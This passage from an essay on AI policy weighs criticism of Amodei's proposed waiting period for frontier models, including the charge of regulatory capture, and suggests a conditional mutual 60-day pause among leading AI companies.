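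### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He argued that a big company with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Safety advocates reply, according to VandeHei and Allen, that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that anyone can download and modify.

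Sacks's argument would be strong against rules for every model, but it is weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models much more capable than earlier ones. The waiting period would still make it harder for a new company to reach the frontier. But Mowshowitz points out that Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. A company looking only for protection would be unlikely to ask for either, though holding these positions while Congress negotiates a bill is harder than taking them in an essay.

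Karpf also objects that the company asking everyone to slow down is the one in the lead. A leader may welcome a slower race simply because it keeps rivals behind, so its request does not show that it fears the technology. But a rule that benefits the company proposing it can still reduce the danger. Whether the waiting period would provide useful time depends on its length and on who must obey it, not on Amodei's motives.

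His motives do matter to rivals deciding whether to trust Anthropic without a law. Anthropic could give them better evidence by offering, for example, to wait 60 days after each new model once evaluators confirm that OpenAI and Google are doing the same. Anthropic would lose nothing by offering if they declined, and if they accepted, each company could rely on the evaluators' reports, provided the government allowed competitors to make such an agreement.
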